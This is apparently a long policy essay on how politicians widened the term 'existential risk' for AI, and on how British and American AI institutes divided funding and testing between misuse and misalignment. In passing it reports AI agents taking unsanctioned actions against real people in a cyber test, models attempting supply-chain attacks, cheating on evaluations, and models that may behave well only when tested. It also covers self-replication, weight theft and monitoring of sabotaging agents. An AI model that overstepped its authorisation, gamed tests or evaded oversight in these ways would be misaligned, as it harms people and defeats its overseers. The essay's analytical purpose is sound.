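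| US Congress, 2022 | Extinction | Any | Humanity's | Yes, by implication |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A threat to humanity as a whole | Loss of control | Humanity's | Not stated |
| Commons committee, August 2023 | A major threat to human life | Mostly weapons and conflict | Unclear | Not stated |
| Government Office for Science, October 2023 | Extinction or societal collapse | Misalignment, poor control and, in one passage, misuse | Humanity's or society's | Not required |
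| Harris on bioweapons and cyberattacks, November 2023 | Millions of lives, perhaps everyone's | Misuse | Humanity's | Not stated |
| Harris on present harms, same speech | The ruin of a person or an institution | Faulty systems and misuse | A patient's, a family's, democracy's | Not required |
| Blunsom to a parliamentary committee | Extinction | Several, including superintelligence | Humanity's | Yes, by implication |
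| Lords committee, February 2024 | A global threat to human life | Loss of control | Humanity's | Not stated |

Harris's speech is the clearest case of widening. If she meant the number literally, calling a bioweapon that might kill millions existential is vertical creep, because it extends the term to less severe harms. Her examples of present harms apply the term to threats to individuals instead of humanity, which is a bigger departure than any change of cause. The Commons committee also applied the term to a less severe harm when it relied on Clifford's forecast of many deaths.

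The Government Office for Science moved in both directions, by letting in temporary collapses and leaving out permanent tyranny.

Congress and Blunsom narrowed the meaning by keeping extinction and dropping the severe trajectory changes that Bostrom had included. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same narrowing, on the grounds that the current debate is mostly about extinction. Amodei and the Lords committee narrowed the cause instead, reserving the phrase for AI that people cannot control.

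Usage was already mixed before 2023. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told The Guardian that simple programs could become "an existential risk" if enough of them were running, and compared them to Ebola and HIV, which do great damage without thinking. The danger he described involved neither a superintelligence nor a criminal. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, moved in the opposite direction from Musk. Swoboda and colleagues recall that in 2016 he dismissed the idea of AI causing extinction, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he called AI an existential risk, but he worried more about malicious use than superintelligence.

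Speakers dropped permanence more often than any other part of the definition. None of the ten usages requires it, except where extinction implies it. A listener therefore cannot tell a collapse that lasts twenty years from one that never ends, and only the second can meet Bostrom's definition.

The definitions show no trend over time either. Congress gave one of the narrowest in December 2022, Harris gave the loosest in November 2023, and the Lords committee gave a stricter one in February 2024.

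### Has anyone counted?

Ten quotations cannot establish a trend, especially when they come from documents chosen because they say something notable about the subject. Establishing one would take a count of every use of the phrase over several years, sorted by meaning. Nobody appears to have published such a count for Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, or for the Congressional Record, its American counterpart. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of artificial intelligence and machine learning in both legislatures and found they were still rising in 2020, but did not count "existential risk".

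*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) provides one rough count of the phrase's use in the press. A search of the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for the phrase together with AI returned more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The first British article appeared in 2007, and interest rose noticeably from around 2017. Nerlich attributed the rise to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms. The count shows that journalists used the phrase more, but it does not distinguish writers who meant extinction from writers who meant a bad cyberattack. The search also took place almost five months before Harris's speech.

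*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted articles by the type of harm they mentioned, not by whether they used the phrase "existential risk". It covered 16,312 articles about harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms into categories. About half the articles mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, while only 7.24%, or roughly 1,180 articles, mentioned existential risks.

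The researchers counted wars and cyber conflicts in that category if they followed from a loss of control over AI, but they put chatbots' advice on building biological weapons under "content safety", alongside hate speech. Like the Lords committee, they sorted partly by cause. They gave a single figure for the whole period, so we cannot tell from it whether the meaning changed.

Another study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), suggests that reporters became vaguer. It found that the share of articles using language associated with danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards, and that the share containing warnings tripled. References to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without further explanation also became more common. A reader who sees an unexplained mention of risk in one paragraph and the word "existential" in the next may connect them, even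 if the reporter did not.

### Changes that resemble widening

California's legislators stretched the word "catastrophic" rather than "existential" when they called an incident that injures 51 people a "catastrophic risk". Some commentators have since described California legislation in terms of existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject, describe the state's vetoed bill SB 1047 as having an alarmist "X-risk" (existential risk) narrative, although the passage they quote refers to "catastrophic harms". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risks.

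These descriptions may be right about what worried the bill's supporters, since the Center for AI Safety helped draft it. But the bill's threshold for some kinds of damage was $500 million. Someone who knew the bill only from these descriptions might think legislators had called a $500 million cyberattack existential.

Specialists mix the terms too. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and supporters of the idea switched between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether the words meant different things. One of their examples is an article by Yoshua Bengio.

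A different argument is that many small harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, a fault or an attack disturbs one system, the effects spread to others that depend on it, and feedback makes the effects worse. Society becomes so fragile that a modest further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

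Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems alone would end civilisation, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

Kasirzadeh keeps Ord's threshold of extinction or an unrecoverable decline and changes only the path to it. That path is also less new than it seems. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", but Bostrom had already described gradual ones, which he called "whimpers", in 2002.

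Harris, by contrast, claimed that the faulty healthcare algorithm was existential for the patient, whatever happened to everyone else. Kasirzadeh would count such a failure as contributing to existential risk only if it helped make a general collapse more likely. Not every social harm would, and Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone can locate them, a politician could apply the argument to almost any harm, and it would be hard to show that they were wrong.

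### An older meaning

The simplest explanation for the loose uses is that "existential" was already a loose word. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "of or pertaining to existence". That definition doesn't limit the word to humanity, and a person who has never read Bostrom would have no reason to add that limit.

In ordinary English, "existential" had also suggested private despair. Nerlich quotes a journalist who joked in January 2022 that the word's meaning had gone "from nervous breakdown to social collapse". A columnist for Oxford University Press (2024) asked whether the meaning was being corrupted and decided not to worry, although the word had become a bit of a buzzword.

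The plain meaning existed long before 2023, so it explains why people could use the phrase loosely but not why they did so that year. The security usage fits the dates better. Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, traces "existential threat" to the 1960s, but its example concerns the meaning of life for women entering their thirties. Grist, an environmental magazine, says the phrase came to mean a danger to something's survival at the end of the twentieth century, and that this sense became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Australian news site Crikey, Dick Cheney, Tony Blair and Condoleezza Rice all used "existential" about terrorism, and the columnist William Safire complained that the word was overused.

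*Existential threat* (Wordsworth, 2015) was already calling the phrase a cliché in January 2015, three months after Musk's remark at MIT. In one of the column's examples, the historian Max Hastings wrote that Islamist terrorists posed no existential threat of the kind Hitler's Germany had. In another, a letter to The Times described an ideology as an existential threat to Islam.

Climate change made the phrase still more familiar. Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg all used it in their campaigns for the 2020 Democratic nomination (Osaka and Yoder, 2020, *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*). Harris used it too. Merriam-Webster reproduces a tweet from October 2020 that credits her with calling climate change an existential threat on the debate stage. The phrase was therefore already part of her campaign vocabulary when she spoke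 about AI in London three years later, so she may not have been widening Bostrom's term.

This is the best-supported explanation for the loosest uses, because the habit demonstrably came first. It also means "widening" is partly the wrong description, because "existential risk" and "existential threat" had separate histories before speakers on AI used both.

### Emergencies and alliances

Securitisation theory is a more political explanation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed it in Copenhagen in the 1990s to explain how an issue becomes a matter of security. On their account, a speaker declares that something valuable, such as a state, a culture or the environment, faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures that it could not justify in ordinary politics. The threat need not be real, and the speaker can choose what is in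 danger, which resembles the way Harris used the word.

The theory fits the usage of 2023 poorly. It predicts that people who called AI an existential risk would ask for exceptional powers, and most did not. Musk had asked for a regulator in 2017, Amodei wanted safety tests and protection for advanced chips, and Harris wanted governments to consider a broader range of harms. The Commons committee came closer when it assigned existential risk to the national security services, but it proposed no emergency powers. Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The theory fits Sanders's 2026 proposal to ban superintelligence much better.

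Coalition-building is a more likely motive for some of the broad language. Fearnley and Habli list several causes of concept creep, including political actors deliberately broadening a term to make a problem seem more serious. Harris did something similar when she extended "existential" to present-day harms. A government that describes discrimination and bioweapons in the same terms can hope for support from people who care about either.

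Most of the direct evidence on this point concerns the word "safety". Nelson wanted it to cover human rights and democracy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also defend a broad meaning, so that researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe work together and both have a voice in politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, told Albergotti he guessed that people who study bias were broadening every word used for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". If he was right, broad language that builds a coalition can also take control of a subject away from the people who named it.

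Campaigners have another reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But this advice appeared two years after the speeches it might explain, and campaigners could follow it by talking about those harms directly, without calling any of them existential.

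### Security agencies and tests

Governments may also have connected existential risk with weapons because they already had agencies that dealt with weapons. The Commons committee's reports support this explanation, since the MPs still gave the job to the security services after dropping most of their evidence about weapons.

Later British ministers also preferred to speak of security. In July 2025 Feryal Clark said in a written answer, available on the website Parallel Parliament, that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks". In February 2026 an MP asked whether the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in another written answer that the register already mentioned AI as a "chronic risk", the government's term for a long-term challenge. These answers let ministers discuss the subject without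 deciding whether humanity might end. They are better evidence that one term replaced another than that "existential" gained a new meaning.

Politicians may also have extended "existential" to misuse because misuse seemed easier to test for than hidden aims, though no study seems to have shown this. Biologists can judge whether a model's instructions would help somebody make a weapon, whereas a model with hidden aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that security testing concentrated on misuse. But ease of testing would more naturally have led politicians to talk about what models can do, as ministers did in Seoul, where they avoided the word "existential".

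### The charge against industry

Some critics think AI companies promoted talk of existential risk because they gained from it. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with American tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the opposite, talking about enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and only the makers of the technology appear able to control it.

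Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the gap between words and conduct. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed a call for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Kayser-Bril says that none of them paused. Kayser-Bril also notes that von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

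Kayser-Bril writes that US government documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. That part of the history is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the White House report of October 2016 mentioned the possibility of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reply that the motive makes little commercial sense. Industries with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, and a company that frightens legislators risks stricter rules. They also note that executives' money and power already gave them influence over policy. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, since it made people more excited and more afraid.

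This reply weakens the charge but does not refute it. A company might accept some risk of regulation if it expected to help write the rules, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow may protect them from competitors. In an experiment reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), people who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present harms, according to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi works. The experiment tested how readers respond to such warnings, so it cannot show why an executive gave one.

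Even if companies did talk about existential risk to distract people from discrimination, that would not explain why the meaning widened. The strategy would have made the phrase more common but kept it narrow, because a company using it would have wanted "existential" to refer only to remote dangers. Such a company would hardly have welcomed Harris's use of the word for a biased algorithm.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

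Several politicians have since used the phrase, or close equivalents, to refer to superintelligence and loss of control. In 2025 a US House committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which was billed as a discussion of competition with China. Zvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, opened his remarks with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control.

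Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told a witness his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" of the time. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes her asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could produce an AI that acted independently. In 2016 Ted Cruz had worried that America would fall behind its rivals in AI. Tokuda's question implied that a rival's success could endanger everyone, including the rival.

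British parliamentarians took up the same theme. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, one MP quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the 2023 extinction statement. The House of Lords debated whether to pause work on superintelligence. Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* quotes a speech that describes machines improving themselves too quickly for people to intervene and seeking power as a means to other goals. The speech cites estimates of a 5% to 20% chance of "an existential catastrophe". The government was more cautious. In January 2026 it answered a Lords question by saying that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

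Sanders went furthest. After an Anthropic employee's public warning, he said the people building AI admitted it "could threaten the future of humanity", according to Common Dreams. On 3 September 2026 he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanded a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. He justified the ban by saying company leaders acknowledged they were losing control. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that in Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim, drafted by a campaign group that warns of "extinction risk".

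These examples suggest a return to the meaning that Musk, Hawking and Altman had in mind, but they come from people who take an unusual interest in the subject. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal survey of public statements, found that only about 20 members of Congress, fewer than one in 25, took artificial general intelligence seriously. Some of the 20 discussed only the race with China. The author used language models to research and score the politicians and called the results subjective and noisy.

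Other leaders still answer questions about extinction by talking about security. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. When MPs asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the dangers of AI, he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

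The categories have also become harder to separate. In 2023 Harris described cyberattacks as something people would do with AI. By September 2026, after several prominent cyber incidents, members of Congress were worried that developers were losing control of their models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A politician who now lists cyberattacks among the dangers of AI may mean attacks by criminals using AI or attacks that a model starts without being told to.

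## How were money, staff and tests divided between misuse and misalignment?

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute has worked on both misuse and loss of control, while the American one has concentrated on misuse. Their published budgets don't separate spending on the two risks, but grants are easier to sort. By February 2026 a British-led fund had raised £27 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 the British government announced £295 million for defences against biological and cyber threats.

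### The British institute's money and staff

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and became an institute that November. According to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, it aimed to tackle both the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligence.

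The AI Safety Institute's early hiring covered both misuse and misalignment. In January 2024 it advertised for someone to lead its tests for loss of control, starting with models that might copy or improve themselves without human supervision. It also advertised for someone to head a team that would study how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.

The AI Security Institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to the institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*. It later grew to more than 100 technical staff. Both totals include staff from every team, so they don't show how many people worked on misalignment.

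In October 2025, the institute's parent department allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a total of £306 million (DSIT, 2025). This was meant to maintain current operations, though inflation would reduce what a fixed £60 million could buy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of £360 million in government backing, which probably includes earlier spending.

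These plans soon changed. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, and members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to its work. Lionel Tarassenko warned that a new department would take 12 months to get going, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to two years of its planned budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the purposes as research, technical standards and testing new systems. All three could concern either misuse or misalignment.

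### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave examples of the risks the institute would study, all of which people cause on purpose: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

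Meyer's headline described this as dropping the focus on safety. Kyle had insisted in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". His statement to the UK Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (2025), repeats the examples of misuse but also cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves". Kyle said the government must not ignore those risks.

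The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

The first three are about misuse. The fourth is mainly about loss of control, although the AI Security Institute's definition of it also includes "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control". The institute also had an alignment team. In a post the next day, it described that team's subject as AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action by themselves, outside human control.

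Judged by the number of research areas, misuse appears to be the larger subject in the AI Security Institute's research agenda but the smaller one on its website. The website gives seven examples of the institute's research. Two of them, cyber misuse and safeguards, are mainly about misuse, and three are about alignment, control and autonomy. The examples leave out chemistry and biology, which the institute also studies.

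A job advertisement from early 2026 is better evidence of a gap. The AI Security Institute was forming a team to study how people might lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI agents, and it wrote that models of such risks were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the institute had spent less on loss of control. Governments had studied biological weapons for decades before anyone built a language model, so misuse researchers had more existing research to build on.

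### What the institute tested

The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols and grades their hacking from novice to expert. It also charts their success at simplified self-replication and AI research tasks. One model can take all of these tests, so the number of models tested can't be divided between misuse and misalignment.

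Test counts don't show the division much more clearly. In May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated evaluations of cyber abilities, each made up of increasingly difficult tasks. Its self-replication benchmark had 50 tasks. The first figure counts whole evaluations rather than tasks, and self-replication was only one of the subjects the autonomy team tested.

Blog posts can at least be counted in the same unit. The institute's list has 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Sorted by title and summary, which is not how the institute sorts them, 22 are mainly about misuse:

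- 12 on cyber abilities or biology
- 10 on crime, or on protecting models from people who attack or abuse them

Another 19 are mainly about autonomy, alignment, control or human oversight. The remaining 56 cover partnerships, testing methods, persuasion and other subjects, or deal with both kinds of risk.

Misuse and misalignment are almost even by this count, but the result depends on four posts that could go in either group. In one, the institute reported that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Another examined why a model called Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software or services that other people rely on. A third found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The fourth reported cheating in all of the institute's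 cyber evaluations.

The count includes these posts under misalignment because the systems did things that nobody had authorised. If they went under cyber instead, the totals would be 26 for misuse and 15 for misalignment. The AI Security Institute's own labels don't settle which category is right, because its "Cyber and Autonomous Systems" label covers both its cyberattack tests and its work on self-replication.

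Secrecy also means that the count of publications probably understates the work on misuse, by an amount that outsiders can't estimate. The institute announced in May 2024 that it had tested models' chemical and biological abilities, yet only two of the posts counted are about biology, both from 26 October 2026. The research agenda omits the details of dual-use science, and the institute wrote that it could not publish everything because the work was sensitive.

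Nine of the ten posts about cyber abilities appeared in 2026, after models had become much better at hacking. In one, the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The name change in early 2025 is a less likely reason for the timing, since the list has no posts mainly about cyber abilities for the rest of that year.

### Grants for alignment research

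The AI Security Institute's clearest spending on misalignment is the Alignment Project, an international fund that it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, which would average £450,000 if they used the whole fund. Each project can receive up to £1 million.

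The grants funded different types of work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and memory affect an AI system's behaviour. A Stanford team is trying to make training more predictable, because a developer can train a strong model without knowing in advance which of many possible solutions training will produce.

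None of these projects is designed mainly to stop a terrorist or a thief, so the £27 million is a fairly good measure of alignment funding. Not all of it is British public money, because the partners include other governments, charities and companies. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The institute also started a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025, with grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure as examples of the research it funds. A critical system might fail because somebody attacked it or because an AI model inside it behaved unexpectedly, so the fund can't be counted under misuse or misalignment alone.

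### The American institute

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first tasks were to write guidelines and test models. In July 2024 it published draft guidance on the risk that people would misuse powerful models. Later that year, it and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

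In November 2024 the American institute set up Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group that included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies. It covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A model that escaped control might threaten any of these, but loss of control was not a separate subject.

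The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from rival countries for security weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour. The British and American institutes had now both dropped "safety" from their names. Kyle had told Parliament that models themselves might be dangerous, but Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control.

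In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. The assessment fits the American centre's new remit, since it covered a foreign model and a demonstrable risk.

The American centre is much smaller than the British institute. The Star reported that the centre would receive about $10 million in 2026. On 25 June that year, the House science committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

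### Philanthropists and companies

Charitable funders sometimes run separate programmes for misuse and misalignment. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical work, most of it relevant to misalignment. Its biosecurity grants came from another programme. The division isn't exact, because biosecurity grants also cover natural pandemics, and research on how attackers get round a model's safeguards can count as technical AI safety.

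Companies have made some commitments in computing power instead of money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for controlling superintelligence. The promise covered only work on misalignment. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so the promise is a poor guide to how much computing power the company used for that work.

The British government's October 2026 package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million was for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. This is far more than the £5.6 million OpenAI gave the Alignment Project, but the two can't be compared directly, because £200 million is the maximum and a credit costs a company only what it spends on running the model, which may be much less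 than the price it charges.

### The figures together

| Date | What was counted | Amount | Misuse or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Initial funding for the British taskforce | £100 million | Both |
| May 2024 | British institute's technical staff | More than 30 | Both |
| 2024 to October 2026 | British institute's blog posts | 22 on misuse, 19 on misalignment and control, 56 others | Separated by title and summary |
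| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical research | About $40 million | Mostly misalignment |
| 2025 | Challenge Fund | £5 million | Both |
| 2025/26 | British institute's budget | £66 million | Both |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project at its launch | Over £15 million | Misalignment |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | £27 million | Misalignment |
| 2026 | American centre's funding | About $10 million | Both possible, mainly misuse by remit |
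| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | British institute's planned budget | £60 million a year | Both |
| October 2026 | Extra money for the British institute | £120 million | Both |
| October 2026 | British biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Mainly misuse, also natural disease |
| October 2026 | British cyber defence | £130 million | Mainly misuse, also rogue AI agents |

The British figure of £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate The Star used, or eight times the American centre's funding for 2026. Money for alignment research grew after the British institute changed its name, since the Alignment Project did not exist before then.

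The grants don't show what share of the British institute's budget went to alignment. Dividing the £27 million in grants by the £66 million budget gives 41%, but this doesn't measure that share, because other organisations supplied part of the £27 million and researchers may spend it over several years. The grants also exclude salaries on the alignment, control and autonomy teams, which the budget covers.

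The government's £295 million for misuse is about eleven times its £27 million for misalignment, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much it cares about each. Part of the larger sum will pay for disease surveillance and medicines, which would be useful in an outbreak that had nothing to do with AI. Laboratories and national defence systems also cost more than mathematicians. A policy that gave both risks equal weight might therefore still spend more on misuse.

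### Measures that serve both purposes

Some work can't be assigned to one cause because it protects against both:

- **Securing model weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A model trying to escape would need to copy the same weights out of the company's computers. Restricting access and blocking large transfers of data would hinder both. The British institute's autonomy team planned to work with the cyber team on testing whether AI systems could break into a developer's network and take the weights.
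- **Testing dangerous capabilities.** A model that can find weaknesses in software could help a criminal, and could use the same skill to get out of a test environment. Persuasion is similar, since a fraudster and a rogue system would both benefit from deceiving people. The institute describes such deception as a "critical link in the risk chain for loss of control".
- **Monitoring.** The institute has studied asynchronous monitoring, in which a person or another model reviews what an AI system has done after the event. It can expose a user who is planning a crime, or a coding agent that is sabotaging its employer's software.
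- **Reporting incidents.** In October 2026 British ministers began considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions both malicious use and AI systems that evade human oversight. A hospital whose network fails may need to report it before anyone knows which of these was responsible.
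- **Checking developers' claims.** The same announcement promises support for AI verification, which checks whether a company really built and tested a system in the way it described. A false claim about safeguards against weapons and a false claim about human control would both matter.

Work on misuse and work on misalignment overlap only partly. Training a model to refuse to help with a weapon does little to stop it from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A more predictable training method, like the one the Stanford team is studying, would not stop a thief from stealing the finished model.

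## Did the wider meaning help or distort that division?

Whether misuse or misalignment deserves more money depends partly on what a government decides to count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period AI misuse has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 50 million people but from which humanity fully recovers. Suppose also that over the same period misalignment has a 0.05% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive.

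| What the government counts | Misuse | Misalignment | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any mass-casualty event | 10% | 0.05% | Misuse, by 200 times |
| Expected deaths | 5 million | 4 million | Misuse, narrowly |
| Chance of extinction | None | 0.05% | Misalignment |
| Expected loss of future lives | Few, after a full recovery | 5 trillion | Misalignment, overwhelmingly |

The last row uses Bostrom's lower bound of 10¹⁶ future lives.

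Someone who uses "existential risk" to mean extinction will look in the third row, where only misalignment has an entry, while someone who uses it for any weapon that could kill millions will look in the first row and find misuse 200 times as likely. They could agree on every fact and still divide a budget in opposite ways. If the wider meaning distorted spending, this is the most likely way it happened.

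Small changes to the numbers can alter two of the rankings. If the misalignment disaster had a 0.07% chance of happening, it would have the highest expected death toll, at 5.6 million. If one in 200 such pandemics ended humanity, misuse would carry the same 0.05% chance of extinction as misalignment.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Researchers often state a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of disaster, but some mean extinction and others include a wider collapse. A government that mistook a 10% chance of collapse for a 10% chance of extinction would enter 800 million expected deaths in the table.

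Cost and tractability (how much a given effort can achieve) also matter. Suppose £100 million could cut either the chance of the pandemic from 10% to 9% or the chance of the misalignment disaster from 0.05% to 0.04%. Spending it on the pandemic would save 500,000 lives on average, while spending it on misalignment would save 800,000, even though misuse causes more expected deaths. But if alignment research were so difficult that the money cut the risk only to 0.049%, it would save 80,000 lives on average, and the government would do better to spend it on misuse.

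### Objections to counting future people

Including future generations would reverse that last result. The disappointing alignment research would save an average of 100 billion future lives, more than any programme against a survivable pandemic could. Many people distrust an argument that settles the comparison so easily.

One objection is that people who are never born cannot be harmed. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On that view the second row of the table is correct, because extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Parfit found a problem with such views. A policy that ruins the planet over two centuries also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its eventual victims would not have existed without it. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, the policy seems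 to wrong none of them.

Other objections accept that future people matter but doubt the size of the number. Their lives might contain more suffering than happiness, in which case their absence would not be a loss. A government also has special duties to the citizens who elect it and pay for its programmes. It might also discount later lives. At 1% a year, a life 500 years away would count for less than a hundredth of a life today. Many philosophers reply that someone's pain does not matter less just because it happens later.

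The calculation also multiplies a very small probability by a very large number, so anyone can produce an enormous expected loss by describing a big enough disaster. This problem is known as "Pascal's mugging". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) concedes that this is a reasonable point but thinks it has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. The invented 0.05% is 5,000 times that limit.

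*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* instead puts the burden of proof on those who warn of extinction. It argues that so much official concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that recent versions of one of the two main arguments, that AI systems will seek power, are not strong enough. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A low bar makes sense for investigating a danger, which is cheap, and a higher one for spending billions on it.

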